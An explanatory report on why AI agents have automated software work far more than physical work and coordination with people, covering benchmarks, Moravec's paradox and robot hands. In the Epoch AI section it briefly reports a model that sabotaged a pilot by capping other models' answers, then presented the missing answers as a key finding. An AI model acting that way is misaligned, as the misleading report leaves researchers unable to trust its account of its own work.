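# What AI agents cannot yet automate outside software: physical work and coordination with people

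## What does it take to automate a business task?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, an email account or the controls of a robot. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug opens the files, changes the code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. The term has no settled definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent broadly as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages.

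So far agents have worked mostly on software. Anthropic sorted about a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. Nearly half were software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. A later Anthropic study found that the share of projects on GitHub, the main site for storing and sharing code, with signs of agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. The software tasks that agents can finish have also grown longer. Agents and robots have taken over far less of the other work businesses need, such as moving, repairing, cleaning and cooking things, and getting suppliers, staff, customers and landlords to agree.

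### Tasks, jobs and the broken freezer

A job is a bundle of tasks, each a unit of work with a result that someone can judge. O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, contained 18,796 task statements for 923 occupations in the version used in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), or about twenty each. A restaurant manager orders stock, draws up the rota, calms an angry customer and deals with broken equipment, and a machine may take over one of these tasks but not the others. Early forecasts tended to assess whole jobs instead of tasks. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne labelled 70 jobs by hand as fully automatable or not, then used a statistical model to extend the labels to 702 occupations. Each occupation got a single probability, which doesn't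 show that some of its tasks may be easier to automate than others.

Automation here means that a machine completes a task without a person doing or redoing any part of it. If a person still does part of the task, the machine is assisting. For example, an agent that drafts orders may save a manager some typing, but it hasn't automated the task if the manager has to reread and correct every order. By this standard, much of what agents do is probably assistance. Anthropic estimated that 73% of the actions in its sample had a person in the loop in some way, which could mean anything from sharing the work to clicking to approve it.

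Business tasks involve roughly three kinds of work: work at a computer, physical work, and work that needs other people's cooperation. Replacing a broken freezer in a restaurant takes all three. The computer work is finding a supplier with the right size in stock, comparing prices and delivery dates, and placing the order. The physical work is wheeling out the old freezer, bringing in the new one without cracking the tiles, levelling it, plugging it in and checking that it gets cold. The staff and the landlord also have to agree on a time, because the cooks must clear the food out first, the passage should stay clear during dinner service, and the landlord holds the key to the back entrance. These kinds of work depend on each other. An agent cannot order the right freezer until it knows the width of the back door, and if nobody has written that down, a person has to measure it.

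Estimates of how much work is of each kind depend heavily on how the kinds are defined. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) had a language model classify the tasks in O\*NET, and it labeled 43.9% of them as needing a body. *Future of Work with AI Agents* looked for tasks suited to purely digital agents and kept only 2,131 of the 18,796, but its filters also dropped tasks that people do once a month or less and occupations that don't mainly involve computers. Neither count separates work that one person can finish alone at a screen from work that needs someone else's agreement.

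### Why software came first

Well before language models became useful at work, economists were asking which tasks suit machine learning. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* describes how Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock used a survey in 2018 to rate 2,069 work activities on 23 factors. An activity scored high if a machine could read its inputs and outputs, data were plentiful, the work followed rules and errors did little harm. Averaged by occupation, the scores ranged from 2.83 to 3.91 on a scale of 1 to 5. Nearly every job scored near the middle, presumably because most jobs mix tasks that suit a machine with tasks that do not.

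Much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt and shifts towards whatever scored well. The score comes from checking each attempt, and Jason Wei's rule of thumb in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) is that the easier a solution is to check, the easier it is to train AI to find one. Wei says a good check rests on an answer that everyone accepts, takes seconds, runs on many attempts at once and tracks quality closely. Ideally, a slightly better attempt also gets a slightly higher score. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, says a model can practise a task if it can restart, make a great many attempts and collect a reward automatically (quoted in Willison, 2025).

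Software meets these conditions unusually well. Programmers write test cases that give a program an input and compare its output with the right answer, and a computer can run a thorough set of them on any proposed solution in seconds. The search for a freezer can be checked only in part. Software can compare dimensions, voltage and price with a list of requirements, but it can't confirm that the supplier will turn up. Once the freezer is installed, a thermometer can show after some hours that it is cold enough, but a kinked drain hose may not flood the floor until much later. If the landlord replies "Thursday is fine", the agent still can't confirm until Thursday that the plan will work.

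Mistakes in software are also easy to undo. Programmers keep every earlier version of their code, so they can reverse an agent's changes with one command, at least if the code has not yet gone live. The restaurant can perhaps cancel its order for a day or two, but nobody can undo dropping a freezer. Messages to people are also hard to take back, and Anthropic's own example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. Only 0.8% of the agents' actions in its sample appeared to be irreversible, but that probably reflects where people have been willing to use agents. Half the sample came from software, so the figure is a poor guide to how often ordinary business involves irreversible steps.

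Tasks also differ in how easily an agent can retry them. An agent can try forty fixes to a program in a few minutes, and a company that trains a model can run thousands of copies in parallel. Looking up suppliers is nearly as easy to repeat. Moving a freezer through a doorway is much slower, and a robot that learned to do it by trial and error would damage many door frames. Wei gives speed of iteration as the reason progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one. People allow even fewer attempts. For example, a landlord who has already turned down three proposed times may stop answering.

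Finally, programmers have published an enormous amount of code, along with the related bug reports, fixes and discussions, and models learned from this record before any reinforcement learning began. Catalogues and purchase orders are also plentiful. But hardly anyone records the forces on a fitter's hands as a cabinet tips over a threshold, so robot developers have to gather such data themselves. The restaurant's manager knows not to call the landlord before ten, and that the landlord was much more obliging when the rent came early, but none of this is written down.

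It is harder to show that these properties, and not something else about software, made the difference. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers have proposed, and that most of them were easy to check. But Wei also notes that a benchmark without an easy check would struggle to become popular. That weakens the inference a good deal, because researchers seldom tested AI on tasks that are hard to check.

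Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink tried to map these properties across the whole economy. They had a language model score every task that needs no body from 1 to 10 on eight features, including how easy the result is to check, how easy the setting is to simulate and how often feedback arrives. They then averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 100. Every physical task got a zero by rule, because they were interested in training that happens inside software. Computer and mathematical occupations had the highest mean score, 56.1, while installation and maintenance scored 11.7 and construction 7.6. The low scores for manual trades mostly measure how much of the work is physical, not how hard it would be to train a robot to do it.

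In desk work, chief executives scored low, although they rank high on older measures of exposure to language models. Power plant operators, who handle little text, rank low on those measures but scored high, because they monitor and control equipment whose behaviour a simulator can reproduce and whose outcomes a computer can check. The average score rose from 37.0 at entry level to 42.9 at mid-level, then fell to 34.2 for executives. This fits the idea that work done through other people is hard to turn into practice material. However, no agent attempted any of the tasks, and the scores don't test the idea because they are a model's judgements under a rubric that already assumes features like simulability and checkable outcomes matter.

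### Moravec's paradox and tacit knowledge

Robotics researchers noticed a similar gap long before large language models existed. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to play checkers or take intelligence tests at an adult's level, but hard, perhaps impossible, to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Others summarized this as Moravec's paradox, the idea that what is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa. Chess is the usual example. Computers have long been able to beat grandmasters, but it is still difficult to build a chess robot that can pick up the pieces.

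Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built these skills into large parts of the brain that work without conscious effort. Abstract thought, which Moravec called "the thinnest veneer of human thought", is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. It feels difficult because people are not very good at it yet. On this account, the fitter easing a freezer round a corner relies on far more elaborate brain machinery than the manager comparing three quotes, and an engineer who wants a robot to do the fitting has to reproduce it.

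Moravec was nonetheless too optimistic about robots. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, found that the near-term forecasts in *Mind Children* had held up well "with one big exception", the continued lack of mobile robots to help around the house. The small companies that made early cleaning and security robots had failed to attract customers. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, expected that computers might soon automate most of people's informational needs and leave construction, repair, cleaning and transport to humans. That describes 2026 fairly well, except for driverless taxis.

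In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would measure how hard a sample of tasks is for people and for machines, then plot the two against each other. Thousands of tasks are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe, but AI researchers find them too dull to mention. Researchers also mostly ignore the many tasks that are hard for both, such as picking next year's hit songs. Without those two groups, the remaining tasks are ones like football, which is easy for people and hard for robots, and searching the web, which is the reverse, so the paradox appears to hold. Narayanan concludes that it describes which problems the field thinks are worth working on and can't be used to predict anything.

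The history of computer vision supports this. Object recognition evolved over half a billion years, and people used to cite it as a standard example of Moravec's paradox. Yet machines became much better at it around 2012, once researchers ran neural networks on graphics chips. Most of the scientific ideas had been around since the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out, but researchers had lacked enough computing power and large collections of labelled pictures.

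Narayanan's objection shows that the paradox is unreliable as a forecasting rule, but it doesn't explain the gap between software and freezers. The properties that favoured software can explain most of that gap without appealing to evolution, because grasping and lifting leave few records and allow few cheap attempts, however old the skill. If evolutionary age sets the difficulty, robots should go on improving slowly, but if data and practice set it, they could improve quickly once somebody finds a cheap way to supply both. Vision is only one case, but it supports the explanation based on data and practice. Narayanan makes a similar point about desk work, suggesting that AI may be held back in law, compared with chess, because nothing can grade millions of legal arguments at once.

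The economist David Autor traced the same gap to the limits of what people can explain. In the 1960s, the philosopher Michael Polanyi had observed that people know more than they can tell. They ride bicycles and recognise faces, for example, without being able to say how. Know-how that people use but have not written down, and often cannot put into words, is called tacit knowledge. Autor applied Polanyi's point to automation in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). A conventional computer program follows explicit rules, so a programmer can automate only what somebody can spell out. That is why bookkeeping and repetitive factory work were automated first, while people kept cleaning, cooking, persuading and managing. Autor's version has an advantage over Moravec's because it covers dealing with people as well as physical work.

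Autor saw two ways to automate tasks that people understand only tacitly. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until explicit rules suffice, as in a factory or an automated warehouse, or they can let a machine infer the rules from examples. Machine learning has since made a lot of progress with the second approach. One of Autor's examples of a tacit task was writing a persuasive paragraph, which language models now do because they have learned from a vast number of paragraphs. Another was cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl, for which no comparable collection of examples exists. So tacit knowledge no longer always prevents automation, but it is still a serious obstacle where the skill leaves no record, as when a fitter feels a trolley start to tip, or a manager hears the landlord say "I'll see what I can do" and understands that the answer is no.

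### Four reasons a task stays human

The fact that a restaurant still pays people to install its freezers doesn't show why the work hasn't been automated. There may be no machine that can do it, for example because no robot on the market can maneuver a cabinet out from behind the pipes in an unfamiliar kitchen. Or a robot may be able to do it, but not reliably or safely enough. Succeeding nine times in ten would be a respectable result in a laboratory. When a software task fails the tenth time, it can be rerun, but a heavy cabinet that tips over may land on a cook.

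Cost can also keep people at work even where a machine performs well. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that AI models improve with more data, larger size and longer training, but with diminishing returns. Getting a model to good accuracy may be fairly cheap, but getting from good to nearly perfect, which full automation often requires, can cost orders of magnitude more. A firm minimising its costs therefore stops at the point where a further gain in accuracy would cost more than the labour it saves, and it keeps people on for the remaining work. In the paper's economic model, partial automation can be permanent even where full automation is technically possible.

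Li and colleagues estimated this for 420 visual tasks across 263 occupations, with help from a survey of 3,778 workers and other experts. If each firm deployed its own system, automation would be cost-effective for about 11% of the wages paid for such tasks, and most of that saving would come from partial automation. The share rises sharply if one system serves every firm in the economy, because the development cost is spread over many users. These estimates cover computer vision alone, without robots. The economics are probably worse for the freezer, because copying a model costs little, but each kitchen needs a physical machine on site for an hour, and somebody has to buy, transport and maintain it.

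A machine could do some of the remaining tasks well and cheaply, but people do not allow it to or do not want it to. Many countries require a certified technician for work that could release refrigerant from the old unit. The landlord may refuse to discuss access with anyone but the tenant, and cooks who would come in early as a favour to their manager may not do so when software asks. Better engineering does not remove these objections, though a long safety record might soften some.

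More than one of these reasons often applies to the same task, and the most obvious one can hide the others. For example, insurers don't have to decide whether to cover a robot that installs freezers until a robot can do that job.

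## How much work outside software can AI agents already do?

### Estimates from rating tasks

Most estimates of how much work AI could take over come from exposure studies, in which people or a language model read short descriptions of job tasks and rate how much AI could help with each. An influential early example is *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock. They counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. Human raters and GPT-4 applied this rule to the tasks in O\*NET. By this measure, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed.

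A task that takes half as long still needs a worker, so AI may only assist with many exposed tasks. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), a report from McKinsey's research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, applies a stricter test. It compares what existing technology can do with the proficiency that each kind of work requires. It estimates that machines could in theory do about 57% of current US working hours, with agents accounting for 44 percentage points and robots for the other 13. The report uses "agent" for any machine that automates nonphysical work and "robot" for any that automates physical work, with or without AI.

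Nonphysical work takes up 65% of US work hours, and on this estimate agents could do about two thirds of it. The nonphysical work they could not do takes up 21% of US hours. Most of it, about 15% of US hours, requires social and emotional skills, such as sensing that a customer is losing interest. Robots could do a little over a third of the physical work.

These figures rest on expert judgement, not on tests of machines doing the work, and 57% is the more cautious of two estimates (the other is 65%). They also count abilities shown only in a laboratory, which helps explain why the study lists cooks, along with welders and warehouse order fillers, among the occupations that robots could mostly take over. Very few restaurants have a robot cook today. Yee and colleagues call the figure a technical potential, not a forecast of job losses, and think adoption may take decades. The study also rates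 activities separately, so it doesn't measure whether a machine that can compare prices, read floor plans and write emails could combine these skills to get a freezer into a kitchen, or how often the result would be good enough to use.

### Real freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, graphic design, video, audio and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and input files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators then compare it with what the professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

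In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects. A month later, McKinsey estimated that agents could do the work that takes up 44% of US working hours. The first figure measures whole projects and the second measures hours of work, so both could be right if agents could already do many of the steps in a project but nearly always got at least one wrong.

The rate has since risen fast. Less than eight months after the first results, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

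Better equipment probably accounts for some of the early rise. For the round that included Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with the company Scale AI, gave each agent a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes, which helped because agents tend to overrate their own work.

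Even so, much of the work was not good enough to sell. One client asked for a new version of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's design looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but up close the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another client sent a scanned floor plan, site photos and measurements and asked for a clean plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was untextured and misshapen.

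To catch that, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry, which makes the grading hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. After some tuning on older models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. It passed 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's projects, while the humans accepted 8.3%. The judge ranked the models in about the right order, but its pass rates for the newest ones were two to three times too high. A ring or an advertisement can't be checked with automated tests the way code can, and an AI judge that can't use the design program properly will miss many of the faults that the AI designer missed.

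On the freelance projects, the agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the time the professional had needed increased. This is surprising because in coding, models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly in some cases. So the length of software task that an agent can complete, a popular measure of progress, is a poor guide to what it can do outside software.

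The index also leaves out much of what freelancers do. The agent starts from a finished brief and never talks to the client, whereas real clients change their minds when they see a draft, or forget to mention requirements, such as a bathroom door that has to open outwards. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that depends on contact with clients, like tutoring, and work done in a team, like project management. Physical work is missing too, because every deliverable is a file. In the bathroom project, somebody had already visited the site, taken the photos and measured the room, and a builder would still have to install whatever the agent designed. The 41.3% is therefore a share of well-specified projects that end in a file, many of them in design and media, and not a share of all remote work.

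### Epoch AI's tests on its own jobs

Freelance briefs contain most of the information the worker needs, whereas an employee often has to find it. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, argued that it would be more informative to periodically test AI on tasks people regularly do at work. Ho tried this in February 2026 with tasks from Ho's own job, and the agents failed all of them.

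Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger version from October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, got about as much background as a new employee would, and made one attempt at each task without human help. Epoch's researchers graded the results by hand against a rubric of what they would expect from a colleague. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

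The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) treats that as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these outputs if an employee had submitted it. The paper also warns against reading 65% as two thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have earned their points on the easier items. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' responses so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow, but it crammed so much into one chart that little came across.

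In a second round in November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. But two Claude models reached contractor level in analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it harder to fix the other weaknesses by telling a model to review and revise its work.

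Eleven tasks at one research group are a small, atypical sample. The test is harsher than ordinary employment, because a new employee can ask questions and gets comments on a draft. Epoch also drops tasks that AI has mastered. It removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The average score therefore understates how much of the work AI already does.

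### Documents, spreadsheets and legal files

Two other benchmarks cover professional desk work more widely. OpenAI's GDPval draws on 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to US GDP. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared the AI's version with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. When OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025, graders rated the best model's work at least as good as the expert's in just under half of cases. By December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

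APEX-Agents comes from Mercor, a hiring platform, which worked with more than 200 experts in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Its tasks are longer and involve several applications. An agent may have to find the relevant facts in a set of documents, build a spreadsheet from them and edit a presentation to match. *Your Job Is Still Safe From AI Agents — for Now* (Urwin, 2026) reported in February that the best of eight models, Gemini 3 Flash, got 25% of the tasks right, with little difference between the professions. All eight are now several generations old, so current models should do considerably better.

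GPT-5.2 matched or beat the expert on 71% of GDPval tasks, scored a little over 20% on APEX-Agents, and completed 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The scores probably differ mainly because some tests demand more than others. GDPval tasks mostly require a single document and provide the material for it. In APEX-Agents, the agent has to find some of the material itself, and in the Remote Labor Index it has to finish a whole project, often with images, sound or 3D models that must fit together. The claim that "AI now matches experts on 71% of professional tasks" is therefore nearly meaningless without a description of the tasks.

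The grading adds further uncertainty. According to Justified Posteriors, an economics podcast that discussed GDPval, human graders agreed with one another only 70% of the time about which piece of work was better, so some of the wins and losses reflect the graders' taste. An average also doesn't show how bad the worst results are. Catastrophic errors, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud, caused 2.7% of the AI's losses. An employer would care much more about one such error than about several dull reports.

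*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticizes GDPval for selecting fields by their share of the economy. It argues that AI's effects are too uneven for this, and that many tasks don't justify the price of the best models. The paper's own benchmark has 206 tasks in fields like chip design, cybersecurity and finance, and deliberately omits government and real estate. That is sensible for tracking the best models, but it makes the scores even less useful for estimating how much of the economy's work AI can do.

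### From good files to whole jobs

AI agents still can't do much of the computer work outside software well, but they are improving quickly. In November 2026, the best model fell short of the professional on nearly six in ten freelance projects, down from more than 97% for the best agent a year earlier. Agents are also getting better at operating ordinary programs with a mouse and keyboard, long a weakness. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents now struggle more with judging what a good result would look like than with operating programs. This fits Wei's rule that AI learns fastest where results are easy to check, since nobody has a quick, reliable way to check whether an experiment is informative or a chart is clear.

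An agent that fails on some tasks also creates work for people. When an agent succeeds on 41% of projects, the client has to inspect every project to find the good ones, and can't yet trust an automated judge to do it. Urwin cites a survey by the software company Workday in which checking and correcting AI output used up 37% of the time AI had saved.

Even a perfect score on these benchmarks wouldn't show that an agent could do the whole job, because the tests supply information that people at work have to gather. Epoch AI looked at why AI doesn't handle even short emails. Replying to a message about a possible job requires knowing whether the recipient is interested and when they are free, and following up on a project requires knowing what the two people last said about it. A benchmark version of the freezer purchase would state the door width and the landlord's hours, which the restaurant's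 manager has to find out.

Much office work also doesn't produce a file. Andrey Fradkin, one of the hosts of Justified Posteriors, argues that AI could write every report and presentation and still not do the core of many desk jobs, which is getting people to coordinate. The benchmarks can't show whether he is right, because none requires an agent to get a colleague to agree to anything. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. Mollick adds that this definition excludes dealing with the physical world and with other people, as well as most jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many.

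## Why is handling objects hard for robots?

### Folding one towel

Suppose a robot with two arms, a gripper on each, and cameras above the table and on each wrist has to take a towel from a laundry basket and fold it. It must first work out where the towel is and what shape it is in. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who explains that the shape is hard to determine because a towel can bunch up in countless ways, while a wooden block can lie on only six sides. A fold may hide the towel's corners, and a crease can look like an edge, so the robot can't plan the whole fold in advance. It grips a ridge of cloth that stands clear of the rest, lifts it and looks again.

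The gripper has to hold the cloth firmly enough that it doesn't slip, without reaching so deep that it drags the next towel along. Its fingers now block part of the cameras' view. If the cloth begins to slide, a person feels faint vibrations in the fingertips and squeezes harder, usually without noticing. A robot with no sense of touch can detect the slip only once the towel visibly hangs lower than it should. It may then have to let go and try again, with the towel in a new shape.

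Engineers call this cycle of acting, measuring the result and correcting the next action closed-loop control. A welding robot in a car factory needs much less of it, because every car body arrives in the same position and the robot can repeat a stored movement. A robot arm that handles varied objects usually runs one loop inside another. The inner loop moves each joint to a target position. Many times a second, it measures the error, which is how far the joint still is from the target, and sets the motor's force with a formula such as

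force = k₁ × error + k₂ × rate of change of the error

where k₁ and k₂ are fixed numbers. The first term pushes the joint towards the target. The second slows it down as it gets close, so that it doesn't overshoot. The outer loop uses the cameras to choose the targets. The inner loop is old and reliable engineering, but it can't help if the outer loop chooses badly: every joint may reach its target perfectly while the gripper closes on air.

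A robot handling a towel would need fewer corrections if it could predict how the towel would respond. Six numbers give the position and orientation of a rigid object, but a towel can bend anywhere, so a program has to track hundreds or thousands of points on it, each pulling on its neighbours. Contact is even harder to predict. Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, explains that the outcome of a grasp depends on tiny deformations and on friction from microscopic features of the surfaces, which are extremely hard to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Robots can learn to walk, fly or do backflips in simulation, but those that learn to handle objects in simulation often fail with real ones.

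Handling a towel on a clear table is still fairly easy for a robot. *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Steve Newman, 2026) lists what else a general-purpose robot worker would need to do. It would have to pick out objects in a crowded room and avoid knocking things over. It would have to plan how to reach a spice bottle at the back of a shelf, for example, and change its plans when a bolt sticks or a child runs into the kitchen. It would also need context, such as where the supplies are, or whether a nursing-home resident's uneven step is normal or a sign of a fall. Newman suggests asking which of these problems an impressive robot video avoided. A video may also show the one success in a hundred attempts.

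### Robot hands and human hands

The human hand has roughly two dozen degrees of freedom, or separate ways its joints can bend, and about 17,000 touch sensors. According to Brooks, each fingertip has about 1,000 of them. He describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University that show how much these sensors matter. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numb, and she takes about four times as long. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match and fumbles to turn it the right way round, although she can see the matches and still has feeling in the rest of her hand.

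Most robots at work today use suction cups or a parallel-jaw gripper, a 1960s design with two fingers that move together and apart. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) surveys more ambitious designs. The leading ones have 20 to 22 independently driven joints, close to the human number, but their sense of touch is further from ours. A well-equipped hand from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi has 1,500 sensing points, less than a tenth as many as a human hand. Strength varies widely. One open-source hand with 16 motors can form all 33 grasps in a standard list, but its peak fingertip force averages only about 2 newtons, roughly the weight of 200 grams.

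Pei considers durability the main obstacle now. Robot hands wear out and, unlike human skin, don't grow back. A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, and manufacturers rate their leading hands for 300,000 to 500,000 cycles, so a hand would last one to two months. This estimate is rough, because the manufacturers' tests may not use warehouse loads. It may also be optimistic, since companies that install robots say some widely used hands break after picking up a 5 kg object only about 50 times.

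Engineers can match or nearly match the human hand on some of these measures, but improving one often makes another worse. A hand with twenty joints needs about twenty motors. If the motors sit in the palm and fingers, they have to be tiny, which makes them fairly weak and prone to overheating. If they sit in the forearm and pull on the fingers with cables, the hand can be light and strong, but the cables rub, stretch and go slack. The same motor command then no longer produces quite the same finger position, and a control model trained on the old positions becomes less accurate. Touch sensors have to go on the fingertips, where the wear is worst. Newman notes that some companies have packed thousands of tiny sensors into a single fingertip, but that none of them can withstand heavy use.

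It isn't clear that a robot should copy the human hand. Pei cites a review of 125 papers that found human-like design brought no benefit for moving an object within the hand. In one experiment, researchers cut the touch sensors on a robot hand from 92 to 21 and kept 93% of its performance. A gripper with two parallel jaws can fold a towel. The best reason to imitate the human hand may be that the robot can then learn more easily from recordings of people.

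### From camera images to movements

Many robots that handle varied objects now run on a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA of the same name made by the company Physical Intelligence. To fold a towel, the model takes in the instruction, the positions of the robot's joints, and images from up to four cameras, including a few frames from the preceding seconds. A second model can break the job into steps, such as "pick up the towel", and pass the current step to π0.7. π0.7 then computes an action chunk, which is the next 50 targets for the arms and grippers. Most of the robots follow 50 targets a second, so a chunk usually covers one second of movement. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 targets before it switches to a new chunk based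 on newer images. Computing a chunk takes time, so the model starts on the next one while the arms are still moving.

Kadam and Parsa (2026) explain in *Vision-Language-Action Models* that predicting several movements at once reduces the build-up of small errors. It also lets a model that runs only a few times a second control an arm smoothly. But it makes the robot slower to react. After each look, π0.7 commits the robot to 0.3 to 0.5 seconds of movement, and a slipping towel may be out of the gripper by then.

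A VLA is trained in stages. It starts as a vision-language model that has learned from pictures and text on the web, so it can already recognise a towel and interpret the word "fold". Developers then pretrain it on a broad mixture of robot data, much of it demonstrations. To record a demonstration, a person usually steers the robot remotely (teleoperation) while a computer stores the camera images and the position of every joint. The model learns to take the camera images from a given moment and output what the person made the robot do next. Finally, developers may fine-tune the model on examples of one job or one type of robot.

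Pretraining data can come mostly from other robots and other tasks. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) set out to get an earlier model to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in unfamiliar homes. They had only about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled, two-armed robots doing housework. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as fixed robot arms, laboratory tasks and captioned web images. The model did much worse when they left out the data from other robots, so movements recorded on one robot can evidently help another.

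For π0.7, Ai and colleagues also used clumsy demonstrations and failed attempts, which developers normally throw away. They labelled recordings with their speed, quality and any mistakes. When the robot is working, its prompt specifies a fast attempt of the highest quality with no mistakes. In a laundry-folding test, adding poorer recordings improved the model if they were labelled this way, but could make it worse if they weren't.

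Imitation can also fail when demonstrators do the same task in different ways. If half of them grasp a towel by its left corner and half by its right, a model that minimises its average squared error would direct the robot to the middle, where it would miss both corners. Physical Intelligence has avoided this since *π0* (2024) by using flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into a plausible movement over a few steps.

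For each training example, let a be the demonstrated chunk of movements, written as a list of numbers, and let ε be an equally long list of random numbers. The training program picks a number τ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two lists:

x = τa + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture x is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated movement. In between, x travels in a straight line from ε to a, so its direction of travel is a − ε. The network v receives x, τ and the context c, which consists of the images, joint positions and instruction. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of

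‖v(x, τ, c) − (a − ε)‖²

which is the squared difference between the direction it outputs and the true one. To act, the robot's computer starts from fresh noise, moves it a short way in the direction that the network gives, and asks for a new direction. π0.7 does this in five steps. So does *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a VLA from Xiaomi, with τ rising by 0.2 each time.

In the towel example, the left corner is −1 and the right corner is +1. At first the network points towards the middle, because the noise could lead to either corner. As τ grows, a value slightly to the right is more likely to have come from a right-corner demonstration, so the later steps move it towards +1. A different starting noise leads to −1, so in both cases the robot reaches for a real corner. Each step runs only about 860 million of π0.7's 5 billion parameters, which keeps the method fast enough for live control.

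### Predicting what the camera will see

A VLA learns which movements go with which images, but its training doesn't require it to learn what those movements will do to the towel. A world action model predicts both the movements and their effects. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni et al., 2026) describes the usual design. Developers start from a video generator instead of a vision-language model, because the video generator has already learned from web video how scenes change over time. They then train it to output a chunk of movements together with the frames the cameras will record during those movements. The training objective adds the flow-matching error for the movements to a similar error for the frames, so the model can learn something from any video of a towel, even one with no record of motor commands.

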